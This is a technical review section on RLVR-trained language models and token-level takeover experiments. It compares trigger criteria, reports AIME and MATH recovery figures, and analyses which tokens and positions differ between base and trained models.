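*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares the criteria on a different kind of pair, two models of the same size that differ only by RLVR. The detailed numbers are in the conference version, *Beyond Magnitude* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The comparison uses three trained models: Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) and DAPO, both based on Qwen2.5-32B, and UniReason, based on Qwen3-14B. Each run produced 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with a limit of 20,000 tokens.

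Each test decides whether to replace the token the base model has just drawn. The entropy test replaces it if base entropy is above a threshold. The KL test replaces it if the average of forward and reverse KL is above a threshold. The signed test replaces it if Δ is below a negative threshold. A fourth test replaces tokens at random.

The signed test needed the fewest replacements to reach the trained model's accuracy in all three pairs, followed by KL and then entropy. Random replacement raised accuracy much more slowly. Depending on the test and the pair, matching the trained model took between 5% and 30% of the tokens. The paper shows the results for KL, entropy and random replacement as curves, and gives exact values for the signed test:

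| Trained model | Base model's accuracy | Trained model's accuracy | Mixed accuracy (takeover rate), from the strictest threshold to the loosest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | 3.02% | 46.15% | 43.65% (9.5%), 43.33% (10.1%), 46.15% (10.8%), 44.90% (11.6%), 42.81% (12.7%) |
| DAPO-32B | 6.67% | 52.50% | 51.98% (8.8%), 51.56% (10.0%), 51.67% (11.4%), 52.71% (13.4%), 51.98% (16.5%) |
| UniReason-14B | 11.46% | 54.58% | 53.65% (5.4%), 53.33% (6.0%), 53.12% (6.8%), 54.06% (7.5%), 53.54% (8.5%) |

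The thresholds range from −0.5 to −0.1 for the two 32-billion-parameter models and from −0.5 to −0.3 for UniReason. ORZ and DAPO start from the same base model, but it scores 3.02% in one row and 6.67% in the other, presumably because each pair of base and trained models used the trained model's prompt format.

Within each row, accuracy no longer rises as the threshold loosens, so even the strictest setting recovered nearly all of the gain. The remaining differences look like noise. This matters for ORZ because the published curve ends at the only threshold that exactly matched the trained model (46.15%), and the two looser thresholds did worse.

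Results for some problems differed from the averages. Accuracy on some stayed at zero at every takeover rate. On a few others, accuracy fell when the trained model supplied a few tokens and recovered when it supplied more. Huang and colleagues examined some of these cases and suggest that a few unfamiliar tokens left the base model unable to continue coherently.

They conclude that the direction of a change is more informative than its size. Their first evidence is that histograms of entropy and KL look nearly the same for text from the base model and text from the trained model, whereas the tail of Δ is mostly negative for base-model text and mostly positive for trained-model text. But that pattern follows from the definition of Δ. The average of Δ over the base model's samples is minus the reverse KL, so it can't be positive, and the average over the trained model's samples can't be negative.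 Any two different models would show this pattern, whether or not either had learned to reason.

The replacement experiment is better evidence, but it also favours the signed test in one respect. At the uncertain, disagreeing position in the table, the base model gives "but" a probability of 45% and the trained model gives it 90%. A KL test replaces the base model's token every time, so "but" ends up in the text 90% of the time. The signed test keeps "but" if the base model drew it and replaces the token only if the base model drew "so", which happens 55% of the time. The signed test therefore makes little more than half as many takeovers, yet "but" ends up in the text 94.5% of the time.

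The difference mostly disappears when counting only effective swaps, meaning those that change the word. The KL test changes the word in 54% of cases and the signed test in 49.5%. The takeover rates in the comparison appear to include replacements that change nothing, so some of the signed test's advantage may come from avoiding takeovers of tokens that were already fine. Comparing the tests by effective swaps would show how much of the advantage remains.

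This argument doesn't explain why KL beats entropy, since both tests ignore which token the base model drew. For the DAPO pair, the order of the tests stayed the same when Huang and colleagues also tried forward KL, reverse KL and the trained model's entropy, so it doesn't depend on one formula. At a takeover rate of about 8%, the entropy test mostly brought in linking words such as "Thus", "need" and "can", while the KL and signed tests brought in more mathematical symbols.

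### Two ways in which entropy fails

Entropy is high wherever several continuations are likely, even if they all lead to the same place. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of a model that hesitates between "company" and "company's". They were studying a version of Qwen3-8B that decides whether two figures in business reports state the same fact. Real decisions in that task include whether a figure belongs to 2023 or 2024, and the choice of "company's" is not one of them. To separate the two kinds of position, they test what happens after a substitution:

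1. Take a finished answer and select the k positions with the highest entropy.
2. At each position, replace the token with each of the m most likely alternatives in turn.
3. Let the model finish the answer n times after each replacement.
4. Count the position as a fork if, for at least one alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a threshold.

This search takes a lot of compute. With 20 positions, three alternatives per position and ten continuations per alternative, a single answer requires 600 continuations. The search also has no control for chance. If a model is almost equally likely to reach either verdict, many continuations will end differently from the original anyway, so positions will count as forks even where the choice of word doesn't affect the verdict. The pivotal-token method in Microsoft's Phi-4 report avoids this by comparing the chance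 of success before and after each token. Because the search starts from a list of high-entropy positions, it can remove false forks from that list but can't find forks at low-entropy positions.

Testing a position is still safer than judging it by the meaning of the words. In the reverse runs of *Sparse but Critical*, most of the words the base model put into the trained model's text looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the words they replaced, yet accuracy fell steadily as they accumulated. Two words that mean the same to a reader can still lead a model to different continuations. Replacing "so" with "thus", for example, may make no difference in one answer but change the result of another.

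Entropy also misses positions where the base model was confident but training changed its prediction. A rule using Wang and colleagues' entropy cut-off of 0.672 for forking tokens would select both uncertain positions in the example table but skip the confident one, where the reasoning model prefers a word the base model almost never writes.

How often this happens depends on the training recipe. *Sparse but Critical* looks at positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1. Unlike cross-entropy, this divergence doesn't contain the base model's entropy as a term. After the cautious SimpleRL training, these positions are mostly ones where the base model was uncertain, but after DAPO they include many where it was confident.

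One cause seems to be the limit that DAPO places on each update. Training stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once that probability has grown by a set fraction, normally 28%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this limit led to more changes at confident positions than a limit of 20% did. A token with a probability of 2% is rewarded for rising to 2.56% under the 28% limit, but only to 2.4% under the 20% limit.

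Huang and colleagues add to the explanation by showing that, if the reward and other factors are equal, the direct push a token receives during training is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. A token with a probability of 2% therefore gets a push 49 times as strong as a token with 98%. The model rarely writes the 2% token, but when it does and the answer is right, the token gets this stronger push. Over many updates, this can overturn a nearly certain prediction.

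These findings may also explain why entropy ranks last among the triggers compared by Huang and colleagues but first among those compared by Shen and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested models trained with RLVR, including one trained with DAPO, which changes many confident predictions. Shen and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the intervening model, and it learned much of its reasoning by distillation. *Sparse but Critical* includes a distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 42,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. The positions where it differs from its base model are more concentrated in uncertain regions than DAPO's, so an entropy trigger would miss fewer of them. But the two studies also differ in the relative size of the models, the gate and the benchmarks, and nobody has yet run all the triggers on both kinds of pair.

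## How much of the gain moves with a few tokens?

When two models are the same size and differ only by RLVR, changing about 2% to 10% of an answer's tokens moves nearly all of the gain from one to the other. For a distilled model, it took about 20% in the one pair tested. The results are harder to interpret when a larger model supplies the tokens, because some of the improvement comes from its size.

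### Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR

The most detailed results are in *Sparse but Critical*. The Qwen Pilot Team paired Qwen2.5-32B with its SimpleRL and DAPO versions on the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and the 30 from 2025. They generated 32 answers to each problem, so each year's accuracy figures are averages over 960 answers. The runs were capped and used Jensen–Shannon divergence as the trigger.

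The table gives the average number of effective swaps per answer at the point where the mixed run had roughly reached the intervening model's accuracy:

| Test and run | Effective swaps | Share of tokens | Primary model alone | Mixed run | Intervening model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL, forward | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | above 25% | 25.52% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL, reverse | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | below 8.3% | 8.23% |
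| AIME 2024, DAPO, forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | above 44% | 44.8% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO, reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% | 8.23% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL, forward | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | above 14% | 12.71% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL, reverse | 31 | 4.73% | 12.71% | below 4% | 5.3% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO, forward | 230 | 6.47% | about 5% | above 33% | 32% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO, reverse | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | below 4.5% | about 5% |

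With SimpleRL, changing 38 tokens per answer tripled the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, and changing 29 lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level. On AIME 2025, changing 13 tokens was enough for the base model to exceed the trained model's score.

On AIME 2024, DAPO's gain is about twice as large as SimpleRL's but takes more than seven times as many token swaps. Most of the difference in swaps comes from DAPO's longer answers. Dividing the number of swaps by their share of the tokens gives a rough answer length of 1,000 tokens in the forward run with SimpleRL and 3,600 with DAPO. Relative to answer length, DAPO needed about twice as many swaps, which is roughly in proportion to its gain. A more sensitive trigger can't explain the extra swaps, since the threshold was higher for DAPO (0.08) than for SimpleRL (0.03).

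Answer length also complicates the comparison between forward and reverse runs. Reversing DAPO's gain on AIME 2024 took 173 swaps and producing it took 280, but the swaps made up a larger share of the answers in the reverse run, which were only about 1,700 tokens long. The lower count therefore isn't good evidence that the gain is easier to destroy than to create. With SimpleRL on AIME 2025, even the raw count was higher in the reverse run.

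The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because each is read off where a noisy curve reaches a target. With 960 answers, chance can shift an accuracy of about 25% by a point or so, so the curve may reach the target a little early. This matters most for SimpleRL on AIME 2025, where the gain is only 7.4 points. DAPO's gains are large enough that the noise hardly affects the conclusion.

### Why the curves are gradual

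In the forward runs, accuracy climbs gradually as the cap rises, with no sudden jump to the trained model's level. In the reverse runs, it falls almost as steadily. The Qwen Pilot Team conclude that the gain is spread over many decisions, each of which helps on average.

The average can also rise gradually when a single token decides each answer. Suppose that 160 of the 960 answers go from wrong to right, each because of one takeover, which might be the second in one answer and the fortieth in another. The curve would rise just as smoothly as if every takeover had slightly improved every answer. To tell these cases apart, one could undo a single takeover in a mixed answer, continue the run many times from that point with and without the takeover, and compare the success rates. Microsoft's Phi-4 report identified pivotal tokens in a similar way.

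A cap always keeps the earliest takeovers, so raising it both adds takeovers and extends help further into the solution. The curve therefore combines these two effects.

The first few takeovers make a measurable difference, and in one study the first alone did. All 1,920 mixed answers that Zhang and colleagues generated for their 120 AIME problems begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. When they made the base model start with that word and gave it no further help, its pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the RLVR gain. Takeovers after that word added another 5.2 points.

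The 35% figure is rough. The base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing "Alright, I" instead of "Alright" gave only 11.61%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a larger effect. In its runs, a short opening cue recovered most of the accuracy gain.

### How a mixture can beat the trained model

Both forward runs on AIME 2025 ended with slightly higher scores than the trained model. The Qwen Pilot Team suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the trained model's failures because it is close to that model but not identical. This is plausible, since the base model still generates the tokens wherever the two distributions differ by less than the threshold, and training won't have improved all of those choices.

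But chance could explain differences of one or two percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated their trained model six times on AIME 2025, its score ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%. The more points a curve has, the more likely it is that at least one will be above the line by chance.

The evidence for the mixture is stronger when each problem gets many attempts. In the large run by Zhang and colleagues, the mixture beat the trained model by 6.1 percentage points on pass@256 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0), probably because its attempts are more varied. The researchers compared the first 300 characters of 16 answers to the same problem and found an average of 15.6 different openings for the base model, 3.2 for the trained model and 9.7 for the mixture. The base model still samples most of the mixture's tokens, so the mixture tries more approaches than the trained model.

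Zhang and colleagues also tested whether mixing whole answers gives the same benefit. For each attempt, they picked the trained model with 92% probability and the base model otherwise. This matched the token-level mixture almost exactly on pass@1 but reached only 61.45% on pass@256, about the same as the trained model alone and 6 points below the token-level mixture. So the benefit depends on combining the models within an answer. They add that their results don't prove that the trained model falls behind because it has lost variety.

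### Other pairs of the same size

The Qwen Pilot Team repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-24B and its SimpleRL version on AIME 2024. The curves have the same shape, rising in the forward run and falling in the reverse run. But the forward threshold was far lower than for the Qwen pairs, so the rule also triggered at very small differences between the models. The Mistral runs support the general pattern, but they don't show that equally few tokens are enough for that model.

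Zhang and colleagues provide an independent test. They trained three base models with one RLVR recipe and chose the positions with the top-token test. These are the results beyond their main AIME experiment:

| Base model | Test | Base pass@1 | Mixed pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 71.10% | 85.25% | 84.37% | 107% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 75.98% | 87.74% | 89.26% | 89% |
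| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 46.15% | 57.50% | 59.27% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2022–2025 | 19.77% | 27.16% | 28.32% | 86% |

The Llama result matters because most takeover studies use Qwen models, and a result found only in them might reflect a peculiarity of Alibaba's pretraining. In the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, recovery also stayed between 85% and 100% across the four AIME years. The three pairs in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* fit the same pattern.

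Together, these studies cover several base models, at least two model families and three kinds of trigger. In most of the pairs, the mixture recovers more than 85% of the gain. This is good evidence that a small share of a model's tokens can transfer most of what RLVR adds to its score on these tests.

### A 0.6B model helped by an 8B model

Shen and colleagues' main pair is much more unequal. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B wrote the text, and Qwen3-8B intervened using its thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. They generated eight answers to each problem. The table shows pass@1 with cross-entropy as the trigger. The last column is calculated from their scores.

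| Benchmark (problems) | 0.6B base | 4% takeovers | 13% takeovers | 0.6B reasoning | 8B reasoning | Recovery against 8B, 13% takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (100) | 29.9% | 56.5% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 97.8% | 74% |
| MATH500 (100) | 27.6% | 44.6% | 73.9% | 72.1% | 97.4% | 66% |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 13.4% | 35.9% | 58.4% | 46.9% | 90.9% | 58% |
| OlympiadBench (100) | 6.8% | 20.2% | 42.5% | 34.3% | 60.0% | 67% |
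| AIME 2024 (30) | 0.4% | 10.0% | 32.5% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 46% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 26.7% | 16.1% | 52.5% | 51% |

The gains are large. The base model almost never solved AIME 2024 problems on its own, but it succeeded in about a third of attempts when the 8B model wrote 13% of the tokens. How to interpret this gain depends on what we compare it with.

The paper's headline recovery of 157% for these runs is measured on pass@8 against the reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B, which didn't write any of the tokens. Measured against Qwen3-8B, the model that did write them, recovery is 86% on pass@8 and 61% on pass@1.

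The AIME 2024 row shows how much the choice of reference matters. The 0.6B reasoning model scores 9.2% there, and the mixture scores 32.5%. Recovery calculated against the small reasoning model on this test alone would be about 365% on pass@1. Reasoning training only gets a 0.6B model to 9.2%, so "restoring" that reasoning can't account for all of the mixture's score. The rest presumably comes from the knowledge and problem-solving ability of an 8B model.

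The same applies to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the second base model that Shen and colleagues tested. They report 112% recovery on pass@8 with a takeover rate of about 16%. Measured against the 8B model that supplied the tokens, recovery is 90% on pass@8 and 66% on pass@1.

A fairer test of reasoning training would be to let the reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B intervene in its own base model's text, but Shen and colleagues don't report that test.

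### How quickly the small model improves

Shen and colleagues describe the recovery curve as sharply nonlinear, with most of the improvement coming from the first few percent of tokens. Average pass@8 is about 41% when the 8B model writes 0.5% of the tokens, 61% when it writes 3%, and 80% when it writes 13%. They take this as evidence that a few early decisions determine the rest of the answer.

As the takeover rate rises, gains slow much less on pass@1 than on pass@8. Up to a takeover rate of 4%, pass@8 rises by about 6 points for each percent of tokens replaced, and between 4% and 13% it rises by about 2 points. Pass@1 rises by about 4 points per percent in the first range and about 2.6 in the second. So later takeovers still help a good deal, but most of that help doesn't show up in pass@8.

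One reason is that pass@8 soon has little room left to rise. At a takeover rate of 4%, it is already 96% on GSM8K and 89% on MATH500. If further takeovers raise the number of correct answers to a problem from two in eight to seven in eight, pass@1 increases but pass@8 doesn't change. Part of the bend therefore comes from using pass@8, although the first takeovers seem to help somewhat more than later ones on both measures.

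### 152 problems gained, 3 lost

Takeovers could also spoil answers that the base model would have got right, so Shen and colleagues counted the problems whose pass@8 result changed at a takeover rate of 13%. The base model had failed 212 of the 400 problems in all eight attempts, and the mixture solved 152 of these at least once. The mixture failed only 3 of the 188 problems that the base model had solved at least once.

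The balance is so one-sided that takeovers must have raised the chance of success on a wide range of problems. But some of the changes would have happened without takeovers. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so two batches of eight would give different results about half the time. A second batch from the unaided base model would have shown how many of the 152 gains were due to chance.

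The count is also a poor test for harm, because a problem that drops from eight correct answers to one still counts as solved. Takeovers may have done this kind of harm to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K. At a takeover rate of 6%, its pass@8 rose from 93% to 97%, but its pass@1 fell from 75.4% to 72.0%. With only 100 problems, this drop could be noise, and pass@1 rose to 88.9% at a takeover rate of 16%. Still, "3 lost" shows only that takeovers rarely made a problem unsolvable in eight attempts, and they could still have spoiled individual answers more often.

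### A distilled Llama model

Shen and colleagues also ran a pair of equal size. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B intervened. The second model is one of the students that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Here the intervening model is also the reference for recovery, so the size problem disappears:

| Takeover rate | Pass@1 | Recovery on pass@1 | Pass@8 | Recovery on pass@8 |
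|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base alone) | 4.6% | – | 21.2% | – |
| about 3% | 12.0% | 12% | 33.8% | 21% |
| about 12% | 38.0% | 55% | 67.9% | 78% |
| about 20% | 55.4% | 84% | 76.1% | 91% |
| Distilled model alone | 64.8% | – | 81.4% | – |

Most of the gain moves, but it takes far more tokens than in the RLVR pairs. Replacing 3% of the tokens recovers only 12% of the gain on pass@1, and on AIME 2024 it raises accuracy only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Pass@1 rises by between 2 and 3 points per percent of tokens replaced throughout, with no early jump.

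The kind of training is a likely reason why some gains take more token replacements to transfer than others. *Sparse but Critical* compares the DAPO version of Qwen2.5-32B with a version distilled from R1, meaning it was trained to imitate R1's answers, and finds that distillation changed the next-token distribution at many more positions. This makes sense, because distillation teaches a model another model's way of writing. If the differences are spread over more positions, a takeover rule has to replace more tokens to transfer them.

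The trigger may exaggerate the contrast, because cross-entropy also triggers takeovers at some positions where the two models agree. Some of the 20% are probably takeovers that didn't change the text, so the figure should be compared with SimpleRL's total takeover rate rather than the 3.86% of effective swaps. The total rate in that SimpleRL run was 7.6%, which is still much lower than 20%.

The pair also has an unusually large gap. Llama-3.1-8B scores 16.9% on GSM8K's primary-school problems with one attempt, but 66% with eight. It can evidently solve many of these problems, and some of its failures may come from not giving an answer in the requested form or not stopping after it. Takeovers that fix these failures would count towards recovery even if they didn't improve the reasoning.

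The Llama result is therefore a useful check on claims about "a few tokens". A fifth of a 2,000-token answer is 400 tokens, enough to write out a complete solution to many of these problems.

### A test outside mathematics

The evidence outside mathematics is much weaker. Shen and colleagues ran the Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B pair on 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four answer options each:

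| Model or run | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 22.5% | 78% |
| 1% takeovers | 18.8% | 82% |
| 3% takeovers | 26.1% | 78% |
| 5% takeovers | 37.1% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 23.0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 63.2% | 78% |

They point out that the mixture beats the 8B model on pass@8, 88% to 78%, but pass@8 means very little on a multiple-choice test. Someone guessing at random among four options will be wrong eight times in a row with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%. Random guessing scores about 90% on pass@8, higher than every model and mixture in the table.

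A knowledgeable model can do worse on pass@8 than one that guesses. Qwen3-8B is right in 63.2% of its attempts, but it tends to repeat the same answer, so when it is wrong it is often wrong in all eight. A model that guesses will eventually hit most of the right answers. The run with 1% takeovers fits this explanation, since its pass@1 went down while its pass@8 went up. AIME doesn't have this problem, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and eight random guesses would succeed less than 1% of the time.

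Pass@1 is the better measure here. Both 0.6B models score slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so there is no sign that reasoning training helped the small model on these questions, which leaves no gain for takeovers to recover. With 5% takeovers, pass@1 rose by 14.6 points, which is 36% of the gap to Qwen3-8B. That is a real improvement if it holds up on more than 50 questions, but it could come from the extra knowledge of Qwen3-8B, which is thirteen times larger. None of these studies includes takeovers outside mathematics with two models of the same size.

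## Which tokens differ between the two models, and where do they fall?

The two models usually make similar next-token predictions when given the same text, which is partly why a few takeovers can account for most of an RLVR gain. How often their predictions differ substantially depends on the training recipe, the measure of difference and the source of the text.

### How many positions differ

In the Qwen2.5-32B comparison from *Sparse but Critical*, the two models nearly agree at more than 98% of positions after SimpleRL and more than 83% after DAPO. In a 3,000-token answer, that still leaves up to 60 positions where they differ after SimpleRL and up to about 500 after DAPO.

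Top-p truncation produces some of this agreement. Suppose the base model gives "so" 95% and "but" 5%, while the trained model gives them 72% and 28%. With p = 0.7, both models keep only "so", and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero, although it is 0.05 for the full distributions. But most positions show almost no difference even without truncation. The pattern also held on science questions from GPQA-Diamond, for Mistral-Small-24B, and for a Qwen3-8B model with nearly twice as many training steps as the Qwen Pilot Team's 7-billion-parameter model.

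Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO changed fewer token positions under a 20% limit on each update than under a 28% limit, but the largest changes were larger.

Akgül and colleagues count the positions where the two models' most likely tokens differ, on answers that base models wrote to MATH-500 problems. The last column compares the base model's average entropy at positions where it would change its top token with its entropy elsewhere:

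| Base model and training | New top token among base's top five | New top token outside base's top five | Mean base rank of new token | Entropy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SimpleRL | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleRL | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, General-Reasoner | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 | 12.6 |

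The training recipe matters even when the base model is the same. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero changed the top token about four times as often as SimpleRL and raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 14.6 points, compared with 7.0 for SimpleRL.

High entropy is expected at these positions, because a small change in probabilities can change the top-ranked token only when the leading candidates are close. Fei and colleagues found that chat-tuned models also disagree with their base models more often where the base model is uncertain, so the pattern isn't specific to reasoning.

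Shen and colleagues report that the disagreement between Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-8B is very strongly concentrated in a small share of tokens. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every token in an answer has the same disagreement score and close to 1 if a single token accounts for the whole total. The average was 0.936. But their score is cross-entropy, which includes the base model's own entropy. That entropy is spread very unevenly across tokens, so two identical models would probably also get a high Gini coefficient. The coefficient for entropy alone would show how much of the 0.936 comes from disagreement.

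The differences also become more concentrated during training. The Qwen Pilot Team scored several checkpoints from one DAPO run on the final model's answers. The largest divergences grew faster than the rest. The set of divergent positions came to resemble the final set slowly at first, then much faster near the end. The sets had to match at the last checkpoint, which is the final model, but the late rise suggests that the positions that differed were still changing late in training.

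### Whose text the models read

To compare two models at a position, an experimenter has to choose the text before it. *Sparse but Critical* takes this text from the trained model's answers, which shows where the base model would have to change to write them. Shen et al. and Akgül et al. take it from the base model's answers, which shows where the reasoning model would have written something else.

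Both choices can hide a difference in method. Suppose the base model tends to solve a counting problem with algebra and the trained model prefers to list the cases. Both models will probably continue with algebra if the text begins "Let x be the number of", and with the list if it begins "List the cases". They then differ at one or two tokens and agree for hundreds, even though the answers they would write on their own have little in common.

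The percentages for the two kinds of text are therefore hard to compare, especially since the studies also use different measures and problems. For RLVR pairs, the choice of text may not affect the total difference much, since Huang and colleagues found nearly the same histogram of KL divergence on both models' text. It probably matters more for the pair used by Shen and colleagues, because Qwen3-8B is given answers in a style very unlike its own. In a takeover run, both models are given text that contains tokens from each, so neither count predicts exactly where the takeovers will fall.

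### Denser changes after supervised fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token, and is a form of distillation when another model wrote those answers. In the available comparisons, supervised fine-tuning changes many more positions than RLVR does.

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen2.5-32B version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 has large differences from the base model throughout the answer, unlike the DAPO version. More of its preferred tokens also fall outside the base model's top three, and more had a low probability under the base model.

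That comparison used different training data for the two models. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same mathematics problems for both kinds of training. One version learned from correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. The other, the UniReason model from the comparison of triggers, learned by reinforcement learning from the final answers alone. The two reached similar scores:

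| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 13.0% | 60.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.0% | 85.0% |
| After RLVR | 55.7% | 87.8% |

Huan and colleagues then looked up how the base model ranked each token the trained versions wrote. The RLVR version had fewer rank changes and a lower KL divergence from the base model than the supervised fine-tuned version, on both mathematics and other tasks. Since the RLVR version also scored slightly higher, the extra changes after supervised fine-tuning were not necessary for a gain of this size.

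The extra changes may come from the teacher's unfamiliar phrasing or from imitation itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers would distinguish these two explanations, but neither study tested it.

The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar contrast in the models' weights. They added up the absolute changes in all the weights and divided the total by the combined size of the weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 0.14% after reinforcement learning and 0.35% after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.14% and 0.94%. They matched the number of training steps and the amount of data, but they don't mention matching the learning rate, which also affects how far the weights move.

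### Where in the answer they fall

*Sparse but Critical* finds that, on average, its RLVR-trained models differ most from their base models near the beginning of an answer. The divergence falls through the middle and rises slightly towards the end. The paper attributes the early peak to the choice of approach, and the late rise to the format of the final answer and the decision to stop. Individual answers vary a lot, with large differences scattered throughout.

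Shen and colleagues find a sharper peak in base-model text. They took the 1% of tokens in each answer on which the two models disagreed most and divided each token's position by the answer's length. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through, and after 20% they were about as common as they would be if spread evenly. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models diverge much more when they commit to a plan than when they carry it out.

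But an early peak could also come from different habits of phrasing. Nothing at the start of an answer shows which style to use, so each model falls back on its own usual opening, such as the "Alright" of the trained model in Zhang and colleagues' study. Later on, both models can follow the style of the text they are reading. The fine-tuned model in *Sparse but Critical* also has its highest divergence near the start, so the early peak is not a special feature of RLVR. (A habitual opening can still affect accuracy, as the "Alright" experiment showed.)

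Repetition may exaggerate the peak in the data from Shen and colleagues. In one example they show, the base model answers a primary-school problem about football goals with a total of 42, then 13.5, and then repeats the second solution indefinitely. Once a text repeats itself, both models can predict the next token easily, so they should rarely disagree. If the attempt takes up the first 500 tokens and the loop runs to the limit of 16,384, the whole attempt falls within about the first 3% of the answer. Shen and colleagues give positions only as fractions of the length, so it isn't clear how much of the peak comes from such answers.

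### How the base model ranked the new tokens

Where the models differ, the trained model's most likely token is usually one that the base model already ranked near the top. At positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, that token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time after DAPO and more than 90% after SimpleRL.

The mean ranks in the table from Akgül and colleagues, 2.14 to 2.39, are consistent with this. They cover only positions where the two models' top tokens differ, so the lowest possible value is 2. A mean of 2.39 implies that the base model ranked at least 61% of the new tokens second, and a mean of 2.14 implies at least 86%.

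Akgül and colleagues' table lists new top tokens from outside the base model's top five in all four pairs, at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, although they write that they observed none. Such tokens make up about 1% of the differences in three pairs and 3% in the fourth. A rate of 0.12% is about one token in a 1,000-token answer.

A high rank doesn't guarantee a high probability. If the base model gives its first choice 99%, its second choice has at most 1%. *Sparse but Critical* therefore also reports probabilities. After DAPO, about 5% of the trained model's first choices at divergent positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, which is at most about 25 tokens in an answer of 3,000. After SimpleRL, almost none did. The team note that these rare cases may still matter for the gain. If a solution needs a few such tokens in a row, the base model might almost never produce it.

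Other training methods promote tokens that the base model ranks much lower. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applies the same measurements to RLRT, a variant of RLVR that aims to increase exploration. At divergent positions, only about half of the trained model's top 20 tokens were also in the base model's top 20. RLRT also promoted tokens with a base probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as the other methods in the comparison. Common recipes such as SimpleRL thus typically stay close to the base model's top-ranked tokens, but RLVR doesn't require this.

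### Are they planning words?

Shen and colleagues claim that takeovers mainly affect planning. In their count, planning words are 17.6 times as common among takeover tokens as in the base model's own answers.

A simple program sorts the tokens. It counts a token as planning if it is on a list of words that includes "first", "therefore", "so", "let", "check", "if", "what", "but" and "wait". It counts numbers, mathematical symbols, brackets and single-letter variables as execution. It leaves out everything else, including punctuation and most ordinary words. The planning shares below are percentages of the sorted tokens only:

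| Tokens counted | Written by | Planning share | Compared with all base-model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All base-model text | Base model | 1.89% | – |
| Top 1% by cross-entropy | Base model | 14.13% | 7.5 times |
| Top 1% by base entropy | Base model | 15.75% | 8.3 times |
| Takeover tokens | Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 17.6 times |

Even among the takeover tokens, two thirds of those sorted as planning or execution are execution tokens, such as numbers and symbols. The other 33.3% are planning words, but their share of all takeovers is lower if any tokens went unsorted. For example, if 100 takeovers included 10 planning words, 20 execution tokens and 70 other words, planning words would make up 33.3% of the sorted tokens but 10% of all takeovers.

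The larger problem is that the 17.6 compares tokens from Qwen3-8B with text from the base model. Qwen3-8B writes more conversationally, so even tokens taken from it at random would probably contain more of the listed words, such as "wait" and "but", than the base model's text does. If these words made up 10% of the sorted tokens in Qwen3-8B's own answers, the takeovers would contain only 3.3 times as many as expected. The researchers don't report the actual share.

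The list alone doesn't separate planning from style. Lin and colleagues treated words like "However" as mostly stylistic when they compared chat-tuned models with base models, but here "however" counts as planning. "Let" can introduce a new strategy or just name a variable, and "so" can come before the result of a sum.

The two middle rows of the table are a fairer test, because the base model wrote all the tokens. In those rows, words from the list are about seven or eight times as common at the selected positions as in the full text. The ratio for cross-entropy ranges from 3.7 on GSM8K to 17.0 on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Base entropy gives a slightly higher overall ratio than cross-entropy, so these words mark places where the base model is uncertain, and comparing it with the reasoning model adds nothing to that finding.

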